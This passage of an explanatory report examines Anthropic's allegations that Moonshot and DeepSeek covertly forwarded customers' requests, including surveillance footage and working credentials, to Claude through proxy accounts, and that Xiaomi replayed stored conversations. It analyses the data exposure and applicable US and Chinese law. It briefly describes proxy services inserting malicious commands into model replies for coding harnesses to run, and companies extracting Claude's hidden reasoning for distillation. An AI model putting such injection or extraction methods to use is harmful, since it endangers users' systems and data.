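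Suppose the first request has 10,000 tokens, each round adds 2,000, and the job takes 30 rounds. The last request then has 68,000 tokens, and the harness has sent a total of 1.17 million, about 94 percent of which the model had already received. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested coding agents on bugs that need changes in several places, found that repeated text made up a similar share of the input, 96 percent.

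In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 software repairs, four times each. This kind of work used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary conversation about code, mainly because of input tokens. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, was among the models that used the most tokens, and about half of its file operations repeated earlier ones on the same file.

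A harness may open files its user isn't thinking about, which is a greater privacy problem than repetition, since repeated text adds traffic but reveals nothing new. Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in a small settings file called .env. If the harness can read that file, the secrets become part of the model's input, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a written instruction not to read secrets does not prevent this. *Impossible to hide secret* (2026), which studied developers' complaints on Reddit, describes a GitHub Copilot user whose .env file, containing private keys, was exposed in this way. Something similar probably explains the working credentials that Anthropic found in both Moonshot's and DeepSeek's traffic.

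Companies can limit what data leaves their machines. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) proposes a small model that does the work locally and sends a large outside model only requests for advice, but those requests can still include source code and private names unless the small model is trained to leave them out. Anthropic did not mention any such filter at Moonshot or DeepSeek, and the credentials suggest that any filter they had did not work well.

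### Forwarding at Moonshot and DeepSeek, replay at Xiaomi

Anthropic said Moonshot forwarded "customer requests", without limiting the claim to programmers or to any one Kimi product. The Chengdu request suggests that Moonshot forwarded more than coding work.

The allegation against DeepSeek is narrower. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text showing that the user was working through a coding harness, then sent selected users' requests to Opus. One of the harnesses was Claude Code, Anthropic's own program, which also works with other companies' models. Because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, a programmer there might have connected Claude Code to DeepSeek and still had the request sent to Claude. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that DeepSeek forwarded questions from its ordinary chat app.

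Anthropic was also less explicit about what DeepSeek's users received. It said outright that Moonshot displayed Claude's responses. For DeepSeek, it made the claim in a heading, "DeepSeek serves Claude instead of its own models", and added that the company's tactics were similar to Moonshot's. The text under the heading describes only the relaying of requests and exchanges. Anthropic probably meant the heading literally, but the text would also fit a system that sent Claude a copy of the request while DeepSeek's own model answered the user.

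Xiaomi, the phone and electronics maker, allegedly replayed stored conversations rather than forwarding live requests. It used Claude to turn long conversations into cleaner training examples, write both sides of new ones, and judge the quality of answers. Many of the stored conversations came through routing services, which let customers choose among many companies' models and are popular in the United States and Europe.

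Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned this from the start. The company offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period, extended the trial, and sent most of its traffic to Claude from about the time the trial was ending. This could have been a plan to attract foreign developers and collect their work, or an ordinary promotion that left Xiaomi with a large store of conversations that someone later found a use for.

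The two methods carry somewhat different risks for users. A company that replays stored conversations has time to remove names and passwords first, though Xiaomi evidently did not remove everything, because Anthropic found names and contact details. When a company forwards a live request, it has only moments to remove such details, and any password in the request is more likely to still work.

### What the traffic figures count

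The table gives Anthropic's totals for the five companies whose traffic it counted. The daily averages are calculated from those totals, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Use of its own customers' requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | None described |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Almost 300,000 forwarded in one ten-day period |
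| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 864,000 | Forwarded, number not given |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | None described |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Replayed from storage |

The "35 million" in news reports is the sum of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges and DeepSeek's 12.1 million. It combines three months of one company's traffic with two weeks of the other's. It also includes requests that no customer sent, such as those that, according to Anthropic, both companies used to extract Claude's hidden reasoning for training. Anthropic counted forwarded requests only for Moonshot. It counted about 300,000, which is about 1.3 percent of Moonshot's exchanges and less than 1 percent of the 35 million.

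That 1.3 percent may understate Moonshot's forwarding. Anthropic described the ten days, which it did not date, as "one instance", so there may have been others. At Moonshot's average rate, ten days would produce about 2.5 million exchanges, and 300,000 forwarded requests would be 12 percent of those.

The forwarded requests average about 56 per account across 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six a day. The 30-round repair job described above would use more than half of an account's ten-day average. By comparison, Alibaba's accounts averaged around 850 exchanges a day each at the peak of its campaign. The proxy may have used some of Moonshot's accounts much more than others, and it may have sent other customers' requests through them too. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

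The 300,000 requests probably represent far fewer separate tasks. If Anthropic counted each round of a harness session as a request, and sessions averaged 30 rounds, there would have been 10,000 tasks. Sending a session's rounds through different accounts would have done little to protect its contents, because each request normally includes the conversation so far.

DeepSeek's total is even less informative about its customers. In February Anthropic had attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to the company. DeepSeek's July traffic would have passed that number in a little over four hours. Anthropic did not say what share of the July traffic came from live users, and it published nothing from which to estimate the share. DeepSeek forwarded about 8,600 requests a day if the share was 1 percent, and 432,000 if it was half.

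### Why send customers' work to a competitor?

The only motive Anthropic gave was that labs rerouted requests to collect exchanges between their users and Claude as training data. It wrote that Moonshot saved at least some of those it forwarded. When the report came out, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to 林承志 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

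Real customers' work is useful for training because it is hard to invent. Records of coding sessions contain actual engineering decisions, details of large programs, and results that a person has checked, which Qian gave as a reason proxy operators might sell them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that Qian's account of the trade rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, but such records are valuable whether or not the proxies sell them. After Anthropic's February allegations, the newsletter Interconnects argued that Claude's agentic behaviour had made it a much more valuable model to distil.

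Moonshot could have collected such data without showing Claude's answers to anyone. It could have replayed stored conversations, as Xiaomi allegedly did, or bought records of other people's Claude sessions, as Anthropic says another Chinese company, SenseTime, did. But live forwarding has an advantage over replay. A stored session contains only the results of what the original model did, so if Claude would have changed a different line of code, the recording cannot show whether that change would have worked. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct developers' computing environments from the transcripts, perhaps to make up for this. When a company forwards a live session, the customer's computer carries out Claude's instructions and returns the real results. DeepSeek's alleged choice of harness users also makes sense if it wanted that kind of data. Anthropic did not explain why the companies preferred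 live requests, so this explanation is an inference from how the systems work.

Another possible motive is to give customers better answers, though Anthropic did not suggest it. Whether this is plausible for Moonshot depends on when the forwarding happened. According to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), Moonshot said at K3's launch that the model "substantially outperformed" Claude Opus 4.8. If that was true, sending K3's customers to Opus would have given many of them worse answers. But before mid-July Moonshot had only weaker models, so Opus might have given its customers better answers.

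If a shortage of computing power was the reason for the forwarding, that would point to a later date. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reports that Moonshot said demand in the first 48 hours after K3's launch had brought its computers close to their limit. Moonshot's own chips did not have to process the requests that Claude answered. But 300,000 requests in ten days is only about one every three seconds, which seems too few to relieve the shortage, even if many of them were long coding sessions. Moonshot also told its users about the shortage and stopped taking new subscribers, so it had at least one other way of coping. No public evidence connects the shortage to the forwarding.

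Moonshot also had more room than DeepSeek to profit from forwarding questions to Claude. At the proxies' lowest prices, a tenth of Anthropic's, even Fable's output would cost about $5 per million tokens. Moonshot charged $15 for K3's output and could have kept the difference. DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4's output, according to Gordon. At the same discount, it would have lost money on any Claude model with an official output price above $8.70, and Opus probably cost more than that. These figures leave out input, which makes up most of the traffic in coding work, and Qian notes that proxies often lose Anthropic's discount for repeated text when they switch accounts. If DeepSeek did forward questions to Claude, it therefore probably had a reason other than customers' fees, most likely to collect training data.

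## Who could have read the data once it left?

When Moonshot forwarded a customer's request, the operator of a proxy service was the first outsider to receive it. DeepSeek's requests probably also went to a proxy operator first, since Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs generally reach Claude through such services.

### Copies at the proxy

A proxy operator can read everything that passes through its server. Even if the connections on both sides are encrypted, the server has to decrypt each request to attach the credentials of one of the operator's own Claude accounts. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the server then holds the full text of the prompt and the answer, along with whatever the user's tools send and receive.

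Anthropic wrote that operators often save these exchanges without their users' knowledge, and that some sell them. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' sessions. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had built it to collect exchanges.

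If Moonshot bought access from a service like that, it gave its customers' work to a competitor. The data could have travelled from China to a server in Singapore and back to a different Chinese company. No public evidence shows that this happened. Anthropic did not name Moonshot's proxy service or say whether the service kept copies.

Some operators do worse than keep copies. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 such services, which found 18 abusing credentials that passed through them. Nine inserted malicious commands into models' replies, which a coding harness might then run on the user's own computer. The 18 are about 4 percent of the services studied, but the share that quietly save requests could be much higher, because customers can't detect it. Honest operators can lose data too. In March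 2026 someone tampered with LiteLLM, a program for routing requests to AI models, and released two versions that stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

### What Anthropic keeps, and who reads it

Anthropic normally deletes API requests and answers within 30 days, but its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists several exceptions. If an automated system flags a conversation as violating the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the system's scores for up to seven. It may also keep text for as long as the law requires or for as long as necessary to combat violations.

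Under the 30-day rule alone, Anthropic would have deleted the Moonshot and DeepSeek traffic before it published its report on 10 September. Even a request from 31 July, the last possible day, would have expired on 30 August. Either Anthropic's investigators took notes in time, or it kept the requests under one of the exceptions, which is more likely because it was investigating the accounts. If the Chengdu request dates from those months and the two-year limit applies, the footage could still be on Anthropic's servers in the spring or summer of 2028.

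Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, a guide for business customers, distinguishes automated scanning, which is part of normal operation, from viewing by employees, who need a listed reason such as a safety investigation. Both probably happened here. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and a person reading one a minute would need about 5,000 hours to get through them, so software must have picked out most of what the investigators saw. But people presumably judged that a user was likely affiliated with the PLA, or at least approved that judgement for publication, and they would have needed to see some of the request or a summary of it.

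The guide also describes a log where eligible customers can see when an Anthropic employee has viewed their text. Even if the proxy's account had qualified, the log would have gone to the proxy operator, not the user in Chengdu.

Different rules apply if the proxy used ordinary Claude subscriptions, as some do. On those accounts, Anthropic lets only designated trust and safety staff read conversations to enforce its policy. It may also train its models on the conversations unless the account holder opts out. Even then, it may use flagged conversations, according to a copy of its July 2026 privacy policy on ConductAtlas, a website that compares versions of such documents. Anthropic did not say which kind of account carried the forwarded requests, or whether it trained Claude on any of them.

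### What the US government could demand

Anthropic is an American company, so American courts can order it to hand over data it has stored. The Stored Communications Act sets the rules for this in criminal investigations. In national security cases, the government can also use National Security Letters and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

| Legal route | Purpose | What it can obtain | What the government needs |
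|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Criminal investigation | Prompts and answers | A judge's finding of probable cause |
| Subpoena or certain court orders | Criminal investigation | Names, email addresses and other account details | Less than for a warrant |
| Preservation request | Criminal investigation | Nothing yet, but the company keeps the data for 90 days | A request from the agency |
| National Security Letter | National security | Limited information about a user's identity | A letter from the agency, without a judge |
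| FISA Section 702 directive | Foreign intelligence | Communications of foreigners outside the United States | A court's yearly approval of the general procedures |
| FISA Title I order | Foreign intelligence | Communications of one particular target | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent |

A warrant is the simplest route to imagine. The proxy trade involves false identities and stolen cards, so prosecutors could seek the contents of the fraudulent accounts as evidence of ordinary crime and receive Kimi users' files along with them. The FBI co-wrote the advisory of 8 September, so it was certainly interested in the campaigns, but nothing public shows that it asked for the contents of the accounts.

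Such demands were rare before the forwarding. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received two demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data in both cases. It also received 20 demands for account details and provided data in seven. It publishes only a range for national security demands, after a year's delay. The range for 2024 was 0 to 99. On that schedule, the range for 2026 will not appear before 2028, and it may be no more informative.

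Section 702 would worry Beijing most, because it exists to collect the communications of foreigners abroad and needs no separate court order for each person. US agencies choose targets by email address or phone number. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, during the period for which Anthropic counted Moonshot's traffic and before DeepSeek's 14 days in July, but collection under it continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing directives remain binding until they expire, and that the surveillance court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying one. Lawmakers have said the court gave its latest yearly approval in March. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers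 Before New Congress*, reported that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027.

Congress had not agreed on a renewal by late November. The main dispute is over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. That requirement would not protect a Kimi user in Chengdu. Letting the law expire would not protect that user much either. The government would then generally need an individual order under Title I, but someone who works for the PLA could plausibly count as an agent of a foreign power.

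An agency that searched for the Chengdu user's own email address would probably have found nothing, because the forwarded requests arrived under the proxy's accounts. It would have had to target those accounts or learn about the file some other way. Anthropic removed part of this difficulty on 10 September, when it announced that it had seen such a file.

Anthropic could also have shared material without a demand. It wrote that it had passed intelligence from its cases to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but did not say whether that included anything from Moonshot's or DeepSeek's users. "Intelligence" in such reports often means account details and methods. In a case about fake dating apps, for example, Anthropic told Apple and Google who published the apps and how the apps evaded review. It could have told officials how Moonshot's proxy worked without giving them any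 footage.

Anthropic's published rules do not settle whether it could have given the data to a government. Anthropic promises not to give governments information about customers or users when they request it without valid legal process, except in an emergency. That promise does not cover information Anthropic volunteers. The July 2026 privacy policy allows it to share personal data with authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to address fraud or enforce its terms. But according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, that policy covers only consumer accounts, not the API.

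Anthropic had refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies partly because Chinese law can compel them to share data with the state. Chinese officials can now make the same argument about Anthropic, which has to obey American law and has publicly said that it saw Chinese users' files.

### What the footage and the passwords are worth

The identity of the person on the cameras may have been the most valuable part of the Chengdu request to a foreign intelligence service. If that person was one of its sources, the service would learn that someone in China was suspicious. If not, it would still learn what sort of person a probable PLA affiliate was watching. The wording of the request might also reveal what had caused the suspicion.

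The camera positions are less useful. They would help someone cross that part of the city unseen only if the set was fairly complete, and hundreds of cameras are a small part of the coverage in a city of more than 20 million people. The data is even less useful for learning the routines at a gate, such as when guards change or trucks leave. That would take footage of the same gate over many days, but the data concerned one individual, so the clips or images may show each site only when that person was nearby.

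Recorded footage also loses value as it ages, unlike a live feed. Elsewhere in the September report, Anthropic described a group linked to Russian espionage that found security flaws in camera streaming services and collected access tokens for its victims' live streams, so it could watch events as they happened. Someone reading the Chengdu file would have had only what one user selected from an archive.

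The working credentials were the greater danger, and other cases in the September report show how quickly criminals use stolen credentials. One group went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Its members also used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys programmers had left in them. These cases did not involve Moonshot or DeepSeek, but they show how much work criminals will put into finding the kind of secret the forwarded requests contained.

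New passwords would have made the old credentials useless, but Anthropic did not say whether it had warned the Chinese companies or the Russian agency. If it did not warn them, the credentials may have kept working until September or later. Anthropic did not name the companies, so a firm could not tell from the report whether it was one of them.

### A leak to a rival, or a careless upload?

No public evidence shows that anyone misused the forwarded data. Anthropic reported no break-in using the exposed credentials, no sale of the Chengdu footage and no intelligence operation based on it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief who logs in with a valid password seldom reveals where the password came from, and an intelligence service would also keep its use of the data secret.

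A Chinese official could still reasonably call this a serious leak. Private companies allegedly sent hundreds of thousands of requests to a rival power's AI industry through resellers who may be dishonest. The official cannot inspect the copies or order anyone in San Francisco to delete them, and American agencies have several legal ways to ask for them. Even if each request might be of little interest on its own, together they could show which state bodies use Kimi, what they are building and which of their systems connect to each other.

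The other view is that the users had already been careless. The person with the Chengdu archive put it into a commercial chatbot, where Moonshot's staff might have been able to read it. Truly secret material should not have been there. Anthropic published only five examples, one of which had a probable link to the PLA.

The second view is closer to the truth for the footage, although a user who trusts a company under Chinese supervision has not agreed to trust an American one. It fits the credentials less well, because the engineer who used Kimi exposed keys belonging to several major companies that may never have put anything into a chatbot.

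## Which Chinese rules could the forwarding have broken?

A Chinese company can break the law by sending certain data abroad without the required approval or consent, even if nobody there misuses it. Anthropic wrote that the labs' handling of users' data was "likely inconsistent with privacy laws", but did not say which. For Moonshot and DeepSeek, the most important laws are Chinese, and several protect state security rather than privacy.

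### Why Beijing could punish the export but not the distillation

Chinese export rules cover data leaving China, while the American complaint is about Claude's answers entering it. If Moonshot's engineers send Claude a coding exercise they wrote, they export only their own work, but if they forward a customer's question, they also send the customer's files abroad. Even if Moonshot uses the same proxy for both and trains on both answers, only the customer's question is likely to cause it legal trouble under Chinese data law.

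No Chinese statute bans training a model on another company's outputs, and the Commerce Ministry had defended distillation on 9 September. That same day, Sputnik reported, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's AI progress to self-reliance and open cooperation and asked Washington to stop making false accusations against the country.

Two Chinese rules could still apply to distillation through fake accounts. Since October 2025, Article 13 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden businesses to use fraud, or to get around technical protections, to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. Article 7 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires companies to train their models on data from lawful sources. A Chinese regulator could argue that using stolen cards to buy answers for training breaks both rules, but that argument would repeat much of the US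 government's case against Chinese companies.

Punishing the export of Chinese data does not cause the same embarrassment. Moonshot can tell Washington that everyone distils and that Anthropic's restrictions are unfair, but it can't use either argument to explain who let its customers' files leave the country.

Forwarding meets the definition of an export. According to the law firm Han Kun's 2022 summary of the CAC's explanation, a company exports data if it sends or stores abroad what it collected in its Chinese operations, or if it lets people abroad access data kept in China. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University, notes that the Chinese term for "outside" the country also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Moonshot would therefore have exported a request as soon as it reached a proxy server in Hong Kong or Singapore,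 even if Anthropic had then blocked it.

### Important data and core data

The main statute on state security is the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). NPC Observer, which tracks Chinese legislation, lists the 2021 text as current in its *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 21 creates two protected classes, important data and core data, and core data relates to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. According to Linklaters' *Data Protected PRC*, most data in both classes is not personal.

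The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, define important data more precisely. It is data from a particular field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaked (translation by Sabio, 2024, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*). Scale matters because a year of footage from a street may be harmful even if one photograph of it is not.

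A company that wants to export any amount of important data must first pass a security assessment by the CAC, under measures issued in 2022. The company assesses itself, then applies through the CAC's provincial branch, explaining why the foreign recipient needs the data and how the recipient will protect it. Moonshot would have been very unlikely to pass, because it would have had to name as the recipient either an American competitor that refuses to serve Chinese companies or a reseller with thousands of false accounts.

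Government departments and regions draw up catalogues of important data, and they either notify companies or publish the classification. Moonshot's best defence is probably Article 37 of the 2025 regulations, under which a company need not seek an assessment for data if no authority has notified it or announced publicly that the data is important. But this exemption only covers data that the company has identified and declared as the rules require, and a company that forwarded requests within moments probably did not check them for important data.

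Data that is neither important nor personal can generally leave China without a security assessment, though secrecy law, export controls and confidentiality agreements still apply. The newsletter Geopolitechs points out that many companies wrongly believe such data needs an assessment.

Two other duties do not depend on the catalogues. A company whose data handling may affect national security must undergo a national security review, and the review's decision is final. After a data security incident, a company must act at once, report the incident to the authorities and notify users. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented publicly when Stan wrote about the investigation on 22 September, though they may have reported privately.

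### Personal information needs a separate yes

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers information about any identifiable person. Consent under Article 14 must be voluntary, explicit and given with full knowledge, according to China Briefing's *Personal Information Protection Law of the Peoples Republic of China* (2021). Under Article 39, a company that sends personal information abroad must give the person the recipient's name and contact details, and explain what the recipient will do with the information and how the person can exercise their rights there. It must also obtain the person's separate consent, meaning consent to that specific transfer.

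A clause about "partners" deep in Kimi's terms of service would therefore not have been enough to establish consent. Chinese law sometimes lets companies send data abroad without consent when they must do so to fulfil a contract with the customer. Moonshot could not easily rely on this exception, because the customer had paid for Kimi and Moonshot could have used Kimi to answer.

Besides notice and consent, the law requires companies to have an approved route for the export. Rules that the CAC issued in March 2024 made this requirement much easier to meet. The thresholds below apply to companies that do not run critical infrastructure, and they count the people whose information a company has exported since 1 January of the current year.

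| Personal information exported | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None |
| 100,000 to just under 1 million people, nothing sensitive | Standard contract with the recipient, or certification |
| Sensitive information about fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract with the recipient, or certification |
| 1 million people or more, or sensitive information about 10,000 or more | Security assessment by the CAC |

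Sensitive personal information includes medical and financial details, biometric data such as face scans, and a person's whereabouts. According to Han Kun's 2024 analysis, the new rules considerably reduced the burden on companies but kept a cautious approach to important data and sensitive personal information.

The 2024 easing helps Moonshot. Under the 2022 measures, a company that handled the personal information of more than a million people needed an assessment before it exported any personal information. Kimi probably had more than a million users, so the first forwarded request with a name in it could have broken the rule. Under the 2024 rules, Moonshot might have been able to forward ordinary questions from tens of thousands of people without any export procedure. That depends on how many people the requests named, which is not public. But the duties of notice and consent still applied,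 and one person's medical record would have been enough to require a contract or certification.

### The rule about prompts

The most direct prohibition is in the interim measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023. Article 11 requires providers to protect what users type into their services and bars them from illegally giving those inputs or usage records to others. This applies to prompts whether or not they contain personal information. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 22 includes providers that offer access through an API. DeepSeek would not be exempt merely because its affected customers used coding harnesses. The measures would not cover a system that a company built only for its own staff.

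The word "illegally" limits the prohibition, so a regulator would still have to show that Moonshot lacked a legal basis for passing the inputs on. Article 21 of the measures leaves most penalties to other laws. If no other law applies, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

Forwarding may also have broken rules on which models Chinese companies can offer. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, a company that builds a public service on somebody else's model should choose one registered with the authorities. Anthropic is very unlikely to have registered Claude. If Moonshot showed Claude's answers to the public as Kimi's, it probably served a model that Chinese officials had not reviewed, which would be a problem even if the questions contained no sensitive data.

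The Cybersecurity Law states the same duties more generally. Article 42 requires network operators to keep user information strictly confidential, and Article 44 bars them from giving personal information to others without consent. Operators must also keep network logs for at least six months. If Moonshot followed that rule, its logs from May still existed in September, and Article 50 of the 2025 regulations lets inspectors copy such records.

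According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the first amendment to the law since its adoption in 2016 took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment raised fines, widened the law's reach abroad and added an article on AI. It also renumbered the law, so the rule that operators of critical infrastructure must store important data in China is now Article 39, though older commentaries call it Article 37.

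### The footage from Chengdu

Moonshot's clearest breach in the Chengdu case may be of the rules on personal information. The file recorded one person's movements across a city, and whereabouts are sensitive personal information. The user could have agreed to the transfer for themselves, but not for the person on the cameras, whose consent Moonshot had no practical way to get. Transferring even one person's sensitive information also required a standard contract or certification. If Anthropic described the request correctly, a regulator could find a violation without deciding whether any military site was visible.

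Whether the footage was important data is less certain, because no known public catalogue lists Chengdu's street cameras. The closest published rule is in the 2021 provisions on data from cars, which record video of the streets they drive through. Under those provisions, important data includes geographic information and the flow of people and vehicles in sensitive areas, such as military administrative zones and defence research and industry units. The Chengdu cameras stood outside PLA facilities and institutes of a military electronics company. The provisions do not apply to chatbots, but a regulator concerned about video from passing cars would probably also be concerned about video from hundreds of fixed cameras. The case would be much weaker if the forwarded data was a few still frames of one pedestrian rather than weeks of video.

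The footage probably doesn't qualify as core data. Officials could classify it that way if it revealed an operation important to national security, but nothing Anthropic published suggests the footage was that sensitive.

State secrets are a separate category, covered by the State Secrets Law as well as the data laws. A state secret is a matter that officials have classified through a legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a set time. Something anyone can see from a public pavement is hard to classify this way. The surveillance of the person could be easier to classify, because the law covers secrets about criminal investigations and the protection of national security. The secrecy authorities, not the CAC, would normally decide whether something is a state secret.

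If the forwarded data included a state secret, criminal law would also be relevant. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes people who illegally provide state secrets or intelligence to foreign organisations, ordinarily with five to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would need to show intent. Moonshot's staff allegedly knew that requests were going abroad, but they may not have known that one of them contained a secret. No public report mentions a charge under Article 111.

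China's Military Facilities Protection Law, last revised in 2021, covers command posts, barracks, depots and training grounds, among other sites. Its definition is broad enough to include almost anything Anthropic could have meant by "PLA facilities". How strictly the law protects a site depends on whether the site is a restricted zone, an administrative zone or neither. In restricted zones, people need military approval to film or to use existing footage. Anthropic did not say which kind of site the cameras stood outside. The law would more naturally apply to the person who used the archive than to the company that forwarded it.

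### What if only Kimi had seen the footage?

The user may have broken the law before Moonshot forwarded anything, by giving a private company surveillance footage of an identifiable person. The user would have done this even if a Kimi model in Beijing had analysed the footage and Moonshot had exported no data.

According to China Law & Practice's *State Council, Regulations for the Administration of Video and Image Information Systems* (2025), the State Council's 2025 regulations on public-security video apply to systems that collect images in public places for public security. Organisations that run these systems must protect state secrets and personal information, and must not misuse or leak the footage. Anyone installing cameras around military zones must first get the military unit's agreement. State bodies can obtain footage for their legal duties, but permission to view an archive does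 not include permission to load it into a commercial chatbot. Article 26 of the Personal Information Protection Law also limits the use of images from cameras in public places to public-security purposes, unless the person filmed separately consents to another use.

What the user risked depends on who they were:

- A member of the PLA would come under the armed forces' own rules. The Data Security Law leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces.
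- A police officer or other official must keep confidential the personal information they see at work. If the archive held secrets, the officer would also be directly responsible for secrecy in their own job under the rules on state secrets that the State Council (2024) revised.
- A contractor working on a government system may not give government data to others without authorisation, under Article 40 of the Data Security Law.
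- Someone with no official role would first have to explain how they got the archive.

If the footage contained state secrets, sending it over the internet without approved protection would have been unlawful even if the server was in China.

The user's mistake does not excuse Moonshot, though it could affect the penalty. Under Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law, a company that proves it was not at fault is generally not punished. Moonshot could argue that it never asked for military footage and did not know customers' requests contained any. But it allegedly chose to send those requests abroad in bulk, and it could have expected some to be sensitive.

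### Passwords, plans and police records

The export rules may barely cover the working passwords in the other Moonshot case. A password to a company's server is not necessarily personal information, and it counts as important data only if it gives access to something important enough. An ordinary commercial password might be general data, which can leave China without an assessment. The companies that owned the passwords would then have to rely on contracts, trade-secret law and Moonshot's general duty to protect user information.

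Much stricter rules would apply if officials have designated the state-owned enterprise in that case an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a telephone network. The enterprise would then have to keep the important data and personal information from its Chinese operations inside China. Article 16 of the 2025 regulations also forbids companies that serve such an operator from giving its data to others without its consent. That ban would cover Moonshot if it was one of the enterprise's suppliers, but perhaps not if an engineer had just opened a Kimi account. The enterprise's name and the terms under which the engineer used Kimi are not public.

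The DeepSeek case involving the Chinese technology company is mainly about trade secrets. The specifications and strategy of a flagship AI programme are valuable to a competitor, but that alone does not make them important data. They would need an assessment if, for example, the programme served the military or an authority had listed such plans as important data. Otherwise, DeepSeek is most likely to have breached Article 11 of the generative AI measures and any promise of confidentiality it made to its customer.

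The police system is more serious because the client was a state body. Article 40 of the Data Security Law requires strict approval before a state body lets outsiders build its systems or process its data. The engineers may have broken that rule, or the terms of their approval, by using DeepSeek at all. If DeepSeek was an approved supplier, it had its own duty not to pass the data on. If the requests included real citizens' ID numbers and movements, DeepSeek also exported sensitive personal information. If they included only code, there was little privacy violation, but the system's design could still be a "work secret", a category below state secrets that covers official matters whose disclosure would do some harm.

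The Russian credentials may not have broken a Chinese export rule. Chinese law protects China's national security, and a password to a Russian government database does not obviously affect that. If the IT operator was in Russia, any personal information in the requests came from abroad. The 2024 rules let a company bring such information into China, process it and send it out again without an export procedure, as long as the company adds no Chinese personal information or important data.

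The same exception may help Xiaomi, because many of the users whose conversations it allegedly replayed were probably outside China. Replaying their data to an American model could break foreign privacy laws such as Europe's, but it would give the CAC less reason to act than the loss of Chinese police data would.

### Fines, and the Didi precedent

The Chinese laws overlap, and the largest possible fine is for privacy violations. The table leaves out confiscated profits and prison sentences. At the exchange rate CSET gave in April 2026, 10 million yuan is about $1.5 million.

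| Violation | Fine for the company | Fine for each person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandling personal information (Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66) | Up to 1 million yuan; in serious cases up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; in serious cases 100,000 to 1 million |
| Exporting important data without an assessment (Data Security Law, Article 46) | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; in serious cases 1 million to 10 million | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; in serious cases 100,000 to 1 million |
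| Breaking core data rules and endangering national interests (Data Security Law, Article 45) | 2 million to 10 million yuan | None specified |
| Avoiding a national security review (2025 regulations, Article 56) | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; in serious cases 1 million to 10 million | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; in serious cases 100,000 to 1 million |
| Passing on a state client's data without consent (2025 regulations, Article 55) | Up to 1 million yuan in serious cases | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases |
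| Failing to secure a network (Cybersecurity Law, Article 61) | 10,000 yuan to 10 million, depending on the harm | Up to 1 million yuan |

DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the Data Security Law leaves out Article 46's higher penalty range for serious cases, so readers who rely on it could underestimate the penalty for exporting important data. The official English text includes both ranges.

For a small company, the fines may matter less than the orders that can come with them. In serious cases, the data security and privacy laws allow regulators to suspend the business concerned, close the company for "rectification" or revoke its licence. An order to stop selling API access, which brings in most of Moonshot's revenue, would hurt the company more than a fine of 10 million yuan. Article 59 of the 2025 regulations, however, allows lighter penalties for a company that undoes the harm or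 commits a first violation with minor consequences. Neither company can retrieve the data it sent to San Francisco, but either could stop forwarding and warn its customers to change their passwords.

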